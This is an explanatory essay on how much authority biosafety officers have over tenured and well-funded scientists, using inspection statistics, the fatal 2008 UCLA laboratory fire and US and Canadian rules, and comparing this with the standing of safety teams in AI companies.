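# The authority of biosafety officers over leading scientists, compared with safety teams in AI companies

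## Who is responsible for safety in a biology laboratory and in an AI company

A biosafety officer advises on work with biological hazards at a university, hospital or company and inspects the laboratories that do it. In the United States the job developed in the late 1970s, after the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, issued its first guidelines on recombinant DNA in 1976. Officers oversee scientists who usually outrank them and whose grants help fund the institution. AI companies have more recently set up safety teams, whose members test models for dangerous behaviour, research safeguards or advise on release. Like biosafety officers, they may have to object to the work their employer values most.

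### What follows a failed inspection

Suppose a biosafety officer inspects the laboratory of a professor who holds a prestigious chair and several large grants, and finds overfilled waste containers and staff whose safety training has lapsed. Universities specify what the officer does next, often in a flow chart. At Tulane University (2023), inspectors send a report within 24 hours to the principal investigator, the scientist who heads the laboratory and is formally responsible for its safety. They return after 30 business days and, if the problems persist, eventually pass the report to the vice president for research. At the University of Southern California (USC, 2024), inspectors who find the problems uncorrected inform the department chair and the institutional biosafety committee, return after five business days, and may eventually consider suspending the laboratory's work.

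Under the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Escalation Procedures for Noncompliance* (2025), the chair of the biosafety committee and a designated official write to the investigator and the department head. The investigator must then submit a plan of correction within three business days.

Actual replies vary much more than that. Basbug, Cavicchi and Silbey (2022), in *Rank Has Its Privileges*, interviewed safety staff at a large research university in the eastern United States. One had sent a professor a list of faults and got back a long, hostile email denying that there were any. Another described a professor with a prestigious chair as "sort of untouchable". The professor had left safety to her laboratory manager, who put the training at the bottom of his list. A third recalled a laboratory that failed two or three inspections in a row. The staff wrote to its head repeatedly.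 In the third letter, they said they would order the laboratory closed if the problems continued, and that federal law would then require the university to tell the agencies funding it.

The third letter, which threatened to close the laboratory, always brought compliance. Basbug and colleagues searched the university's records and found that it had never closed a laboratory over safety violations, although it had done so over financial misconduct and scientific fraud. The lack of closures may not mean much, since a threat that always works never has to be carried out. It is more telling that a professor could disregard two letters before anything happened. This account comes from the inspectors, not the professors, but the university's inspection records are consistent with it, showing more violations in the laboratories of tenured and well-funded investigators.

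*Constructing Consequences for non-compliance* (2021) shows how far sanctions can go. It is a set of excerpts, issued by the American Chemical Society's safety division (DCHAS), from a study by the sociologists Ruthanne Huising and Susan Silbey, who observed a private university they call Eastern from 2001 to 2007. Federal environmental inspectors had recorded more than three thousand violations there, all but one of which both sides considered minor, and Eastern agreed to build a system for managing laboratory hazards, including a catalogue of consequences. For a moderately serious incident, the catalogue lists warnings, a review by peers, a written correction plan, or a suspension of activities until the plan is ready or complete. For a very serious one, the university can also bar a person from buying or using regulated materials, revoke the laboratory's authorization, suspend its research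 funds, close it, or discipline people up to dismissal. Staff handle most minor faults by talking to whoever is at the bench, and very few incidents escalate.

Eastern's committee had particular trouble deciding who would tell a professor that the laboratory was dirty. It settled on a chain of responsibility that runs from the professor up through the academic hierarchy and leaves out the safety staff. The safety officer who finds a fault is therefore not responsible for it and, in most cases, cannot punish anyone for it.

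### The roles in a US research university

The principal investigator has primary responsibility for safety in a biology laboratory. The University of Pittsburgh's *Responsibility, Authority, and Resources for Biosafety* (2008) makes investigators "directly responsible" for the safe operation of their laboratories, from training staff to reporting spills, and makes department chairs responsible for every laboratory under them. Many investigators also have tenure, which means a university can dismiss them only for serious cause and after a formal procedure. Tenure exists to protect academic freedom, and some scientists treat how they run their laboratories as part of that freedom. The National Academies' *Safe Science* (2014), a report on academic chemistry, describes research groups as "fiefdoms" whose heads may regard an outsider's inspection as a violation of academic freedom.

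Investigators at Eastern also complained that the university held them accountable for faults they often could not correct. Many of the faults that inspectors repeatedly reported were overcrowding or broken fume-hood sashes and eyewash stations. A professor could order a first-aid kit, but only the facilities office could repair an eyewash station, and that office was notoriously behind with its work.

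The biosafety officer normally belongs to the environmental health and safety (EHS) office, which also handles chemical, radiation and workplace hazards. At the University of Pittsburgh the officer reviews research plans, approves containment equipment, manages audits and investigates accidents. Approving equipment is a real power, but the role began as an advisory one. In *The Making of a Biosafety Officer* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2023), David Gillum, who had worked in biosafety for 28 years, quoted a 1979 NIH monograph that described the officer's principal function as being to "advise" the investigator, the committee and the laboratory worker. *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure* (2026), which draws on conversations among biosafety professionals, compliance staff and researchers, argues that US biosafety staff still lack the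 authority or structure to act decisively. This is partly the profession's judgment of its own standing, but it fits what the interviewed inspectors described.

The institutional biosafety committee, a local body made up largely of scientists, gives permission to do the research. The division of labour at the University of Alabama is fairly typical. After an investigator registers a project, the biosafety officer assesses its risks and checks the facilities. At its monthly meeting, the committee approves the project, attaches conditions, sends it back for revision or refuses it. Afterwards the officer inspects the laboratory, both on a schedule and at random, and the committee reads summaries of the inspections.

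The vice president for research ranks above them and answers for all of the university's research. At Michigan State University, the EHS office is part of this vice president's division. The vice president wants to keep grants coming in and to avoid trouble with the agencies that award them, and these two interests can conflict.

Those agencies apply the outside pressure. Under NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, the agency may suspend or terminate an award when an institution breaks the rules. For select agents, the pathogens and toxins that a laboratory may possess only with federal registration, the Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* includes orders that suspend the activities of just one principal investigator.

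In August 2026, NIH published a draft policy, *Request for Comment* (2026), that would replace the guidelines it has used in successive versions since 1976 and would cover biohazards generally, not only genetically engineered material. Institutions must now report significant violations to NIH within thirty days. According to a comparison that NIH (2026) issued with the draft, they would in future have to report any compliance violation, such as work without the committee's approval, and post their incident reports on a public website. The draft is open for comment until October 19, 2026, and is not yet binding.

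### The four biosafety levels

Officers and committees match precautions to hazards on a four-step scale, which federal health agencies developed.

- Biosafety Level 1 is for organisms not known to cause disease in healthy adults, which researchers can handle on an open bench with ordinary good practice.
- Biosafety Level 2 is for agents of moderate hazard, such as *Salmonella*, and adds restricted access, specific training and ventilated cabinets for procedures that could create splashes or airborne droplets.
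- Biosafety Level 3 is for agents that can cause serious or fatal disease when someone inhales them, and it requires controlled entry and air that flows inward, away from the corridor.
- Biosafety Level 4 is for agents such as Ebola virus that pose a high risk of life-threatening disease, often without a vaccine or treatment, and researchers there work in sealed cabinets or in full-body suits with their own air supply.

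Biosafety levels give an officer a fixed standard to cite. Once a committee has assigned Level 3 to a project, an investigator who props the door open has broken a condition of the approval, whatever anyone thinks of the officer's judgement. Most academic work is done at lower levels, which leave more to discretion. The University of Alabama, for instance, assigns only Levels 1 and 2.

### The matching roles in an AI company

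In a company that develops large AI models, capability researchers have the role closest to the investigator's. They design models and try to improve them at writing, programming, science and other tasks the company chooses. The safety team is the closest equivalent to the biosafety officer, though its members are often researchers themselves. Executives, above all the chief executive, allocate staff and computing power, set launch dates and usually decide whether to release a model. The board of directors appoints the chief executive and can remove them. No one has quite the same role as the funding agency, which can withdraw money from a university on safety grounds under rules written in advance, although investors can withhold money for their own reasons.

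Training a model means running it on data and adjusting its many numerical parameters to correct its errors until it performs well. The longest stage can use thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and shorter rounds afterwards shape the model's skills and behaviour. Releasing a model means letting people outside the company use it, either through a product or programming interface that the company controls or by publishing the parameters for anyone to download.

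People can raise a safety objection at several stages. They may object before a large training run because the safeguards for the model it is likely to produce do not exist yet. They may object during training if tests on a partly trained version reveal a dangerous ability. Once the model is finished, they may object to the company's own staff using it internally, with access to code and computers, before any outsider has seen it. They may also object to its release, which most company safety frameworks (published policies on which risks a company tests for and what follows) treat as the main checkpoint. After release, a company can still restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall parameters that others have downloaded.

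A biosafety committee reviews a project before it starts, and usually knows which organism the investigator plans to use. But an AI developer cannot be sure what a model will be able to do until it has trained the model, so the best evidence for an objection tends to emerge after the company has paid for the training.

### Formal and relational authority

A person's place on an organisation chart only partly determines whether they prevail. Formal authority is the right to give orders under a law, a rule or a job description. Relational authority is the ability to get people to comply voluntarily, which a person earns through repeated dealings with them. Gillum learned about this difference as a graduate student, in a class where his university's biosafety officer taught that the person with the authority to shut a laboratory in theory might not be the person who could do it in practice.

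A dispute about doors shows that an officer can have the first kind of authority without the second. *To Hive or to Hold?* (Huising, 2015) compares Eastern's biosafety officers with its health physicists, the staff who oversee radioactive materials, in 71 laboratories that dealt with both groups. The biosafety officers had plenty of formal authority. They inspected the laboratories and helped write the terms of each laboratory's internal licence, and their chief chaired the committee that approved the research. One term required doors to stay closed in any laboratory rated Level 2 or higher.

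Researchers hated the rule that laboratory doors stay closed. One said she and her colleagues would have to get up about forty times a day, and argued that opening doors with chemicals in hand made a spill more likely. The officers came once a year, reprimanded people for open doors and left without learning how strong the resentment was. When Eastern gave each department a safety coordinator, researchers complained to the coordinators, who asked the officers which regulation required closed doors. The officers conceded that none did. They had made the rule on their own professional judgement. The coordinators recommended dropping it, and the university replaced every sign at that biosafety level telling people to keep the door closed.

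The health physicists had imposed the same rule in the same laboratories, and no complaint about their version reached a manager. They came by every week or two, listened to the grumbling, agreed that the rule was a nuisance and insisted on it anyway. After one such exchange, a health physicist looked in over the next two days and waved.

Huising attributes the difference to the relationships the health physicists had built. The episode does not fully isolate that cause, because the officers' rule also had no legal basis, and the coordinators might have accepted it if the officers could have cited a regulation when questioned. But nobody asked the health physicists about the legal basis of the rule, because of their standing with the researchers.

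### What the comparison is meant to answer

The comparison with AI companies is meant to identify what enables a person charged with safety to prevail over someone the institution badly wants to keep, and which of those things a safety team has or could acquire. A chief executive can tell a researcher to stop a training run, move them to another project or dismiss them, whereas a university president rarely gives a tenured professor an order about research and works instead through deans, committees and persuasion. Star researchers, whose reputation or scarce skill makes an employer reluctant to lose them, can make a chief executive hesitate by threatening to join a rival, but the chief executive still has the right to give the order.

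A safety team that convinces the chief executive may not need to convince the researchers, while a biosafety officer with the university president's full support may still have to win over the professor. But if the chief executive wants the model released, the safety team has to oppose someone with more formal authority over it than any professor has over a biosafety officer.

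## What inspection records show about tenured and well-funded investigators

Safety staff are likely to remember the professors who ignored them, so interviews may overstate how common such professors are. Inspection records offer a check, but Undark's *Warning* (2016), an article on laboratory accidents, reports that no government agency or association of universities systematically tracks safety violations at academic laboratories. Much of the evidence therefore comes from one university, where Basbug and colleagues interviewed safety staff and analysed inspection records.

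### Five years of inspections at one university

The records cover 236 laboratories in nine departments from 2006 to 2010. Tenured professors headed 182 of them and untenured professors headed the other 54. Department safety coordinators inspected twice a year and recorded 5,057 violations, an average of 6.6 per laboratory per year. Each laboratory had the same inspection team throughout, and all coordinators used the same protocol and form, so a stricter inspector or a new checklist cannot explain a rise in a laboratory's count. Some teams may still have been stricter than others, which is one reason to adjust for department.

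Basbug and colleagues expected more violations from tenured investigators and from those with more research money. The opposite was also plausible for tenure, since an untenured scientist under pressure to publish might neglect safety, while a tenured one could take the time for it.

They tested both expectations with regression, which estimates how many more violations go with one characteristic among laboratories that are otherwise alike. The characteristics they held constant included the investigator's age, sex, race and years at the university, the laboratory's number of people, publications and department, and the year. In the table, "significant" means that so large a figure would occur less than one time in twenty if there were no real relation.

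| Comparison | Laboratories | Extra violations with tenure | Extra violations per unit of log funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenure alone | 236 | 2.3 (significant) | not included |
| Tenure, with controls | 170 | 2.9 (significant) | not included |
| Funding added | 153 | −0.8 (not significant) | 0.66 (significant) |
| Citation record added | 55 | −2.1 (not significant) | 1.2 (significant) |
| Each laboratory against itself in other years | 176 | not included | 0.82 (marginal) |

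The first four rows come from random-effects models, which compare laboratories with one another and with themselves over time. These models assume that whatever else makes a laboratory careless is unrelated to its funding or its head's tenure. The last row comes from a fixed-effects model, which drops that assumption and tests only whether a laboratory had more violations in years when it had more money. Anything constant about the laboratory, such as its head's temperament, cancels out.

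With controls, tenured investigators had about 2.9 more violations a year than untenured ones, a large gap against an average of 6.6.

The models use the natural logarithm of each laboratory's yearly funds, so the funding figure of 0.66 is the predicted increase in violations when a budget is multiplied by about 2.7. Doubling a budget from $700,000 a year, roughly the typical amount in these records, to $1.4 million predicts about 0.46 more violations (0.66 times 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2). A laboratory with an average record would go from 6.6 violations to about 7.1. Even a tenfold increase in funds predicts only about 1.5 more violations.

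These effects are modest and very uncertain. The 95 percent interval for the effect of doubling funding runs from almost zero to about 0.9 violations. The simple correlation between log funding and violations is 0.20, so funding alone accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in violations, and many well-funded laboratories must have had good records.

### Whether tenure or money matters more

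When the model controls for funding, the estimated effect of tenure falls from 2.9 more violations to 0.8 fewer, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Perhaps tenured investigators have more violations only because they have more funding.

Basbug and colleagues correctly report that tenured scientists in their records broke the rules more often, but they have not shown that tenure is the cause. The margin of error around the new tenure estimate runs from about 5.7 fewer violations to 4.0 more, so it still includes the original estimate of 2.9 more. Tenure and funding tend to go together, so their effects are hard to separate, and the new comparison also loses 17 laboratories. Running the earlier model on the remaining 153 would show whether the change came from adding funding or from losing laboratories, but the published table does not include that result.

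AI companies do not offer tenure, so the finding would hardly apply to them if investigators were careless because they were protected from dismissal. It might apply if the cause were an institution's dependence on the people who bring in its money.

The evidence on funding is more consistent. The association between funding and violations persists among the 55 investigators whose citation records the researchers could find, so the explanation is not simply that better scientists attract more money and also run messier laboratories. But 55 is a small group, and in the comparison of each laboratory with itself, the estimate is only marginally significant. If there were no real association, chance would produce an estimate that large between one time in twenty and one time in ten. The researchers count their third hypothesis, that violations rise as an investigator's funding grows, as confirmed,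 although this particular test does not meet the usual standard for significance.

A second version of the test gives a stronger result. Basbug and colleagues ranked laboratories by funding each year. Compared with funding below the median, funding between the 50th and 75th percentiles was associated with 1.4 more violations, a difference that was not statistically significant. Funding from the 75th to the 90th percentile and from the 90th to the 95th was associated with about 3.2 more violations in each case, and funding in the top 5% with 5.6 more.

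That last figure estimates how the same laboratory's record differs between years in different funding bands, not the gap between rich and poor laboratories. Few laboratories are likely to have gone from the bottom half to the top twentieth within five years, so the estimate of the full difference is mostly based on smaller moves. Its margin of error runs from about 1.5 to 9.7 violations. The general upward pattern is more believable than the exact size of the last step.

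### Whether larger laboratories simply have more to find

A well-funded laboratory may have more people, fume hoods and bottles of solvent, and so more for an inspector to find wrong. A higher count of problems may not mean that its head cares less about the rules or feels freer to ignore them.

The controls deal with part of this objection. With funding in the model, each additional person is associated with only 0.007 more violations, or about 0.14 for twenty people. Each publication, a measure of how much work a laboratory does, is associated with about 0.08 more. Neither figure is significant. The funding effect remained after the model included headcount and publications, so they do not fully explain the pattern.

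But headcount is a poor measure of how much there is to inspect. Two groups of eighteen can differ greatly in floor space, number of hoods and the amount of hazardous material they handle, and money buys all of these. Publication counts are an even worse measure, because a group can run dangerous experiments all year and publish little. The comparisons of each laboratory with itself, including the 5.6 figure, adjust for publications but not for headcount. A laboratory that won a large grant, hired ten people and filled its benches would show more violations in those models even if its head's attitude had not changed.

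A researcher would need a rate, such as the share of hoods with faults or the share of people at the bench without eye protection, to separate the effect of a laboratory's size from that of its head's privilege. Basbug and colleagues had only counts. Their interviews still suggest that size is part of the explanation, since coordinators described investigators who expanded their groups beyond what they could supervise. More supervisors might help in such a laboratory, but they would help less in one whose head thinks she is too important to follow the rules.

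### What counted as a violation

Every violation counts the same, whether an inspector found an untidy bench, mismanaged chemical waste or someone working at a faulty fume hood. A laboratory with eight trivial faults therefore looks worse than one with two dangerous ones. Some faults may also have been outside the investigator's control. Professors at Eastern complained about this when the facilities office left their equipment unrepaired.

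The records also combine all hazards, and scientists may treat biological ones differently. *Why is Regulatory Compliance So Difficult?* (Silbey, 2022) reports laboratory fieldwork on 33 safety practices. Researchers complied consistently with 15 of them, including logging radioactive material, cleaning biosafety cabinets and posting warnings about work with lentivirus, a type of virus that biologists use to carry genes into cells. They decided case by case whether to wear gloves or lab coats, even when colleagues nearby were working with lentivirus. Their compliance with rules on keeping corridors clear was mostly symbolic.

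Silbey explains the pattern by what scientists thought was at risk. The law covers risks to bodies and the environment, but scientists also worry about contaminating an experiment and about colleagues they cannot trust. They reliably followed a rule when all four were at stake. In one case, a scientist found that someone had left a radioactive spill in a shared oven without signing the log, and demanded that the person come forward. The scientist later said that the spill could cause a burn at most, and that the poor hygiene was more worrying.

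An all-hazards count may therefore include many breaches of the rules that scientists take least seriously, and it is weak evidence of whether well-funded biologists are careless with pathogens. The figures are also old, dating from the first years of the university's safety system, and the authors acknowledge that this may make the university look weaker on safety. They also warn that industrial laboratories could produce different results. In an article from the Russell Sage Foundation, an author whose work began with university laboratories argues more generally that most large organisations contain "niches of ungovernability" occupied by executives or highly skilled experts. That argument is based on experience, and nobody has tested it with comparable records from a company.

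### Deny, dispute, delegate

To learn what investigators did after an inspection, which violation counts don't show, Basbug and colleagues relied on 105 interviews with department coordinators and the central safety staff. They held some interviews while the inspections were under way and the rest between 2017 and 2019, after noticing the pattern in the records. They sort the responses of high-status investigators into three kinds, according to when the investigator stops taking part.

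Some investigators deny that the rules have anything to do with laboratory safety, so they ignore both the report and the repairs. The professor who ran one coordinator's worst laboratory had received the same findings for several years. The coordinator would go through them with the student or technician responsible for safety, then return a few weeks later to find nothing done. When the department's safety committee intervened, the professor said of the findings, "I didn't think they were important."

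An investigator who disputes a finding accepts that there are rules but argues that the finding is wrong, for example because the containers don't hold that much waste or the experiment doesn't require lab coats. Some professors also object to who delivers the findings. One coordinator emailed a list of findings under his own name and got a furious reaction, which he attributed to his not being a faculty member.

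An investigator who delegates accepts the finding and leaves a student or laboratory manager to deal with it. Delegation is normal in a large laboratory, and the university itself relied on a safety representative in each laboratory, usually a student or the manager, to make weekly checks. Delegation fails when the investigator takes no further interest, because a student has little power over a senior colleague who will not wear goggles. Coordinators said that students in some groups would have been glad to help but got no support from the head of the group.

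The paper explains these findings with a psychological theory that people with power concentrate on their own goals and screen out whatever seems peripheral. The interviews are consistent with this theory but cannot test it, because nobody interviewed the investigators. Staff beliefs may also have played a part. According to a senior administrator, safety staff believed that tenure put professors beyond criticism. If so, some officers may have given up authority they actually had.

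Basbug and colleagues stress that the persistent offenders were a small minority of the faculty and of those who received reports of violations. They could not say how common each kind of response was.

### How the staff pushed back

Safety staff usually began with reminders and further explanation. If those failed, they threatened to bring in someone the professor could not ignore, such as the department head or the federal Environmental Protection Agency. When a laboratory could not or would not comply, the safety staff sometimes fixed the faults themselves.

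One senior scientist, who headed his department, kept failing to take his annual online safety training. The coordinator made an appointment and spent two hours going through it with him in person. The scientist commented on what would and would not work in his laboratory, learned some things about chemical waste and suggested better ways to handle biological waste. This approach worked, but a coordinator could use it with only a few people.

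Repeated visits had failed to improve the worst laboratory, but it improved after the departmental committee stepped in. The professor began asking questions, and the staff answered each by citing the regulation or university policy behind the request. The coordinator said the laboratory still needed prodding. Coordinators said they could get an unresponsive professor to act only with support from other faculty.

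The series of three letters that ended in the threat of closure was the most formal of these tactics. The first asked the professor to clean up and said that inspectors would return in a few weeks. By the third, inspectors had found the same faults at least twice. Staff often mentioned closure, especially in training sessions, but talked less about notifying the federal agencies that funded the work. The university had never closed a laboratory over a safety violation, but investigators had some reason to take the threat seriously, because it had closed laboratories for other kinds of misconduct and had informed the agencies at once when it did.

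### The fire at UCLA

Safety staff at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had no equivalent of the third letter. Patrick Harran had joined UCLA in July 2008 as a tenured professor with an endowed chair and $3.2 million to set up his chemistry laboratory. On December 29, Sheharbano "Sheri" Sangji, a 23-year-old research associate in the laboratory, was drawing tert-butyllithium, a liquid that ignites in air, into a plastic syringe when the plunger came out. The liquid set fire to her clothes, which included a synthetic sweatshirt but no lab coat. She died of her burns eighteen days later.

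Baudendistel (2009), in *Investigation Report*, reconstructed the events for Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety agency. On October 30, two months before the fire, UCLA's chemical safety officer inspected Harran's laboratories. He had started inspecting laboratories that month and covered about 250 chemistry laboratories. He found people working without eye protection, gloves or lab coats, and more flammable solvent outside the safety cabinets than the fire code allowed. He told the graduate student who showed him around that everyone had to wear a lab coat, and sent Harran a written report on November 5.

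Investigators customarily had thirty days to correct such faults, although no university policy set a deadline. Harran emailed to ask whether he could wait until his group moved to its permanent space one floor up. Baudendistel shows that the officer agreed, although he was only "vaguely aware" that the move was due in December. Basbug and colleagues, who open their study with this case, write instead that the safety staff did not follow up. The thirty days would have run out more than three weeks before the fire. New space might have helped with storing solvents, but the group could have started wearing lab coats without moving.

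A second visit might have achieved little. The manager in charge of laboratory inspections told Baudendistel that his office had no enforcement authority and that its findings were "basically" recommendations. If an investigator ignored a report, the inspector could normally only issue another, though he could ask the director for help with a serious problem. The director, by contrast, said that inspectors could shut a laboratory down if they saw something serious, but he could not recall it ever happening.

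The office had known for years that researchers were not wearing lab coats. In 2000 the manager published a list of the most common violations in a newsletter, and it included a lack of protective equipment. He compiled the list again in about 2004 and found the same problems. In November 2007 a student without a lab coat caught fire while working with alcohol near a flame and spent about a week in a burn centre. A week before Sangji's accident, an explosion injured another student who was wearing neither lab coat nor gloves. The manager said it was hard to convince professors, and "if the professors didn't enforce it, nobody did." Almost nine months after the fire that killed Sangji, Baudendistel went to interview the student burned in 2007 and found the student at his bench without a lab coat.

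The safety staff also lacked the expertise to question how Harran's group handled the chemical. Huising and Silbey, in *Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance*, write that laboratories escape regulation partly because outsiders find scientific work hard to understand. At UCLA, Harran demonstrated the transfer to safety staff the day after the fire, using a needle that a deputy fire marshal remembered as an inch and a half or two inches long. The manufacturer's instructions called for a needle one to two feet long. When Baudendistel asked whether the method had been appropriate, the marshal said he would not know because he was not a chemist. The safety officer's checklist before the fire had covered coats, gloves and eye protection, but not needles.

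Harran told investigators that he encouraged his staff to wear lab coats, but lab members said he knew people were not wearing them and did not insist. He also said that a senior researcher had trained Sangji, but the researcher could not recall giving her any formal training. Harran admitted that he had never checked whether the training took place, which is close to what Basbug and colleagues call delegation.

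The case is weaker evidence that star researchers get special treatment. Safety staff knew that people in virtually every laboratory at UCLA went without protective equipment, and Harran had been there only four months when the inspector called. The records show that the safety office had repeatedly found the hazard and had no reliable way to make anyone remove it, but not whether a less eminent newcomer would have been refused the extension. Full compliance with the inspection report might not have saved Sangji either, because an ordinary cotton coat was not enough protection against this chemical. When a colleague tried to smother the flames with his own coat, it burned too.

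### How the charges ended

Cal/OSHA fined UCLA $31,875, and the university did not appeal, according to the Daily Bruin (2009). The Los Angeles Times' *State fines UCLA in fatal lab fire* reported that the violations included UCLA's failure to correct problems its own inspector had found. By early 2012 the university had introduced stricter inspections, handed out more fire-resistant coats and improved its training on chemicals that react with air, according to the Los Angeles Times (2012).

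Baudendistel's report listed involuntary manslaughter among the possible charges. Prosecutors instead charged Harran with four felony counts of wilfully violating state safety standards, which carried up to four and a half years in prison, according to the Associated Press's *Settlement in case of UCLA chemist in fatal fire*. They also charged the University of California with felonies, but dropped those charges in July 2012 when its governing board agreed to improve safety across its campuses and endow a $500,000 scholarship in Sangji's name. UCLA's vice chancellor for legal affairs told the Daily Bruin (2012) that her death was "a tragedy but not a crime".

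In June 2014, Harran reached his own agreement with prosecutors, who would drop the charges if he met its conditions over five years. He agreed to teach summer chemistry courses for college-bound students from the inner city, perform 800 hours of community service in UCLA's hospitals and pay $10,000 to the burn centre where Sangji had been treated (Los Angeles Times, 2018). Her family called the agreement little more than "a slap on the wrist".

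Harran's peers also penalised him. In November 2015 the American Association for the Advancement of Science announced that he would become a fellow, an honour its members award to one another. Sangji's family wrote to object, and within two weeks the association decided not to make him a fellow.

On September 6, 2018, a judge dismissed the charges nine months early because Harran had met the conditions, as Chemistry World's *Criminal charges dismissed early against UCLA's Patrick Harran* reports. Prosecutors objected. Sangji's sister told the Los Angeles Times that she learned of the decision five days later and that the family had planned to speak at the final hearing. Harran was still a professor at UCLA. Basbug and colleagues describe his conduct as criminal negligence, but the case ended without a trial, so no court decided whether it was.

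## Where biosafety officers sit and whom they report to

At UCLA, the safety office's own managers disagreed about whether it could shut down a laboratory. The main US biosafety rules would not have settled the question even if the work had been biological. They specify when an institution needs a biosafety officer and what the officer does, but they let the institution choose the officer's rank, budget and superior. The select agent rules and Canadian law give the officer a stronger position.

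### When an institution must have an officer

The NIH Guidelines cover research with engineered genetic material at institutions that take NIH money for such work. They require a biosafety officer wherever researchers work at Biosafety Level 3 or 4, or grow engineered organisms in volumes above ten litres. An amendment effective September 30, 2024 added laboratory research on organisms with a gene drive, a genetic element that spreads through a population faster than ordinary inheritance would allow (NIH, 2024). The officer must also sit on the institution's biosafety committee, and NIH's *Biosafety Considerations for Contained Research Involving Gene Drive Modified Organisms* (2024) specifies this for gene drive work. Tulane University includes its officer on its committee because it does Level 3 research.

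A university that stays below those thresholds may appoint an officer anyway. The University of Alabama has one, although it assigns only Biosafety Levels 1 and 2. But such a university could make biosafety a small part of someone's job without breaking the NIH rules.

Under the Guidelines, the officer's duties are to inspect laboratories periodically, report significant problems and violations, plan for spills and staff contamination, and advise on security and safe technique. None of these duties includes giving orders to investigators. The reports go to the committee and to "the institution", and the Guidelines let the institution decide who receives them on its behalf.

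Universities add their own rules. The New Jersey Institute of Technology's *Policy on Biosafety* requires researchers to report significant incidents to the officer immediately. NIH requires immediate reporting to the officer only for some accidents. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, a summary of its current rules, a spill that may have exposed someone at Level 3 or 4 must be reported at once to NIH, the committee and the officer. For a definite exposure at Level 2, the policy lists only NIH and the committee.

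### Officers who can act for the institution

Under the select agent rules, an institution registered to hold listed pathogens and toxins must appoint a Responsible Official, who needs federal approval after an FBI security check. The regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, requires this person to have "authority and responsibility to act on behalf of the entity". The official must be physically present at the institution, not just available by phone, and must ensure that every registered space is inspected annually. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Responsible Official Resource Manual*, an institution can have only one official at a time, with an approved alternate to step in when the official is away.

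The manual also requires the institution to place the official high enough for people working with select agents to recognise the official's authority. The official must be able to influence operations, staffing and facilities directly. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* states that an institution that gives the official too little authority "has failed in one of its primary responsibilities". A university can therefore break the select agent rules by giving its safety officer too little authority, even if nothing has gone wrong in a laboratory. The NIH Guidelines contain no such provision.

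The Responsible Official's authority covers only select agents. Colorado State University requires both committee approval and the official's oversight for such work, according to *Select Agents*, its page for researchers. If the same person serves as biosafety officer, they may speak for the university in one laboratory but only advise in the one next door. The university chooses the official and pays their salary.

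Canada requires an officer for much more ordinary work. Under its Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, an institution needs a federal licence to work with most microbes that cause human disease, and it must designate a biological safety officer to get one. Under the regulations, the officer inspects laboratories, checks licence applications and communicates with the regulator, the Public Health Agency of Canada. The officer can require people working under the licence to hand over relevant records. If someone knows about a breach and fails to correct it, the officer must inform the licence holder in writing.

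The written notice makes it harder for a Canadian university to claim later that it did not know. The officer contacts the regulator on the licence holder's behalf, so the notice does not give the officer a private channel for complaints about the university.

### Where a disputed finding goes

Suppose an officer finds a group concentrating a virus in a centrifuge, a step not listed in the project's registration, and the investigator insists that the registration covers it. The committee that approved the project is the natural body to decide who is right. At Virginia Tech, for example, the committee reviews the officer's inspection results and any policy violations. But if the committee sides with the officer and the investigator carries on regardless, an administrator has to act, and which one depends largely on where the officer works.

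Many officers work in an EHS office that belongs to facilities or general administration. The EHS director would take the dispute to a vice president who is also responsible for buildings, budgets and insurance. This vice president has little to lose if the investigator's grants shrink, and can get a broken eyewash station repaired, which the professors at Eastern could not do. But these administrators do not supervise faculty. They need a dean or the provost to penalise a professor, and the dean or provost will also hear the professor's side.

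At some universities, including Michigan State, the environmental health and safety office reports to the vice president for research. A safety dispute there goes to someone who is closer to the work and can often hold up a project or its funding, but who is also judged on grant income. Disciplining a productive investigator has immediate drawbacks, while a federal penalty for doing nothing is only a possibility, so granting another extension can seem sensible.

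A compliance office has less reason to protect a particular investigator. Its head often answers to the president or the university's chief lawyer, and success means avoiding trouble with regulators. In the centrifuge dispute, the office might therefore concentrate on getting the registration amended, when the more urgent question is whether the machine is releasing droplets into the room. In the white paper *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure*, David Gillum and Kathleen Vogel argue that institutions facing unclear rules often choose what they can defend in a later review over what best fits the hazard.

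The provost, a university's chief academic officer, has influence over promotion and pay that the other administrators mostly lack. Provosts also have to recruit professors and persuade them to stay. The National Academies' *Safe Science* recommended that provosts work with faculty representatives to make safety a criterion in decisions on promotion, tenure and salary. It also recommended that presidents show that safety was a core value of the institution, and that department chairs create ways for investigators and safety staff to work together. These recommendations give responsibility to people who already have authority over professors. They would have less effect on a full professor with tenure, who has no further promotion to seek, although salary would still matter.

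The committee and the administration are not always independent. At UNT Health in Fort Worth, the EHS office issues the *Investigator's Guide to IBC*, which explains how to get the committee's approval for a project. Having the safety office run approvals may keep them consistent with inspections, but it may also give that office's superiors influence over both.

These comparisons are based on what each administrator stands to gain or lose. Basbug and colleagues had records from only one university, so they could not test whether investigators break fewer rules under one reporting line than another.

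### Larger teams, more part-time officers

A biosafety officer who reports to a powerful superior still needs time for follow-up checks. Tran (2025), in *Trends in Demographics Among Biosafety Professionals*, analysed five surveys of people responsible for biosafety in the United States, each with between 356 and 580 respondents. The share working in one-person teams fell from 29.9 percent in 2013 to 18.2 percent in 2024, while the share in teams of five, the largest category, rose from 20.9 to 36.7 percent.

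But more respondents were doing the job part-time. The share who spent a quarter of their time or less on biosafety rose from 24.5 percent in 2013 to 39.4 percent in 2023, the last year for which there are figures. The share who spent more than three quarters of their time on it fell from 41.9 to 34.2 percent. A larger team may therefore provide no more hours of biosafety work than a smaller one did.

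The percentages are shares of respondents, not institutions. A team of five can return five questionnaires and a one-person office only one, so large teams may be overrepresented. If every member of every team were equally likely to answer, one-person teams would make up about 42 percent of the institutions in the 2024 survey, down from about 56 percent in 2013. This rough calculation treats every team in the largest category as having exactly five members. It shows the same downward trend as the published figures but suggests that one-person teams are much more common than 18 percent would imply.

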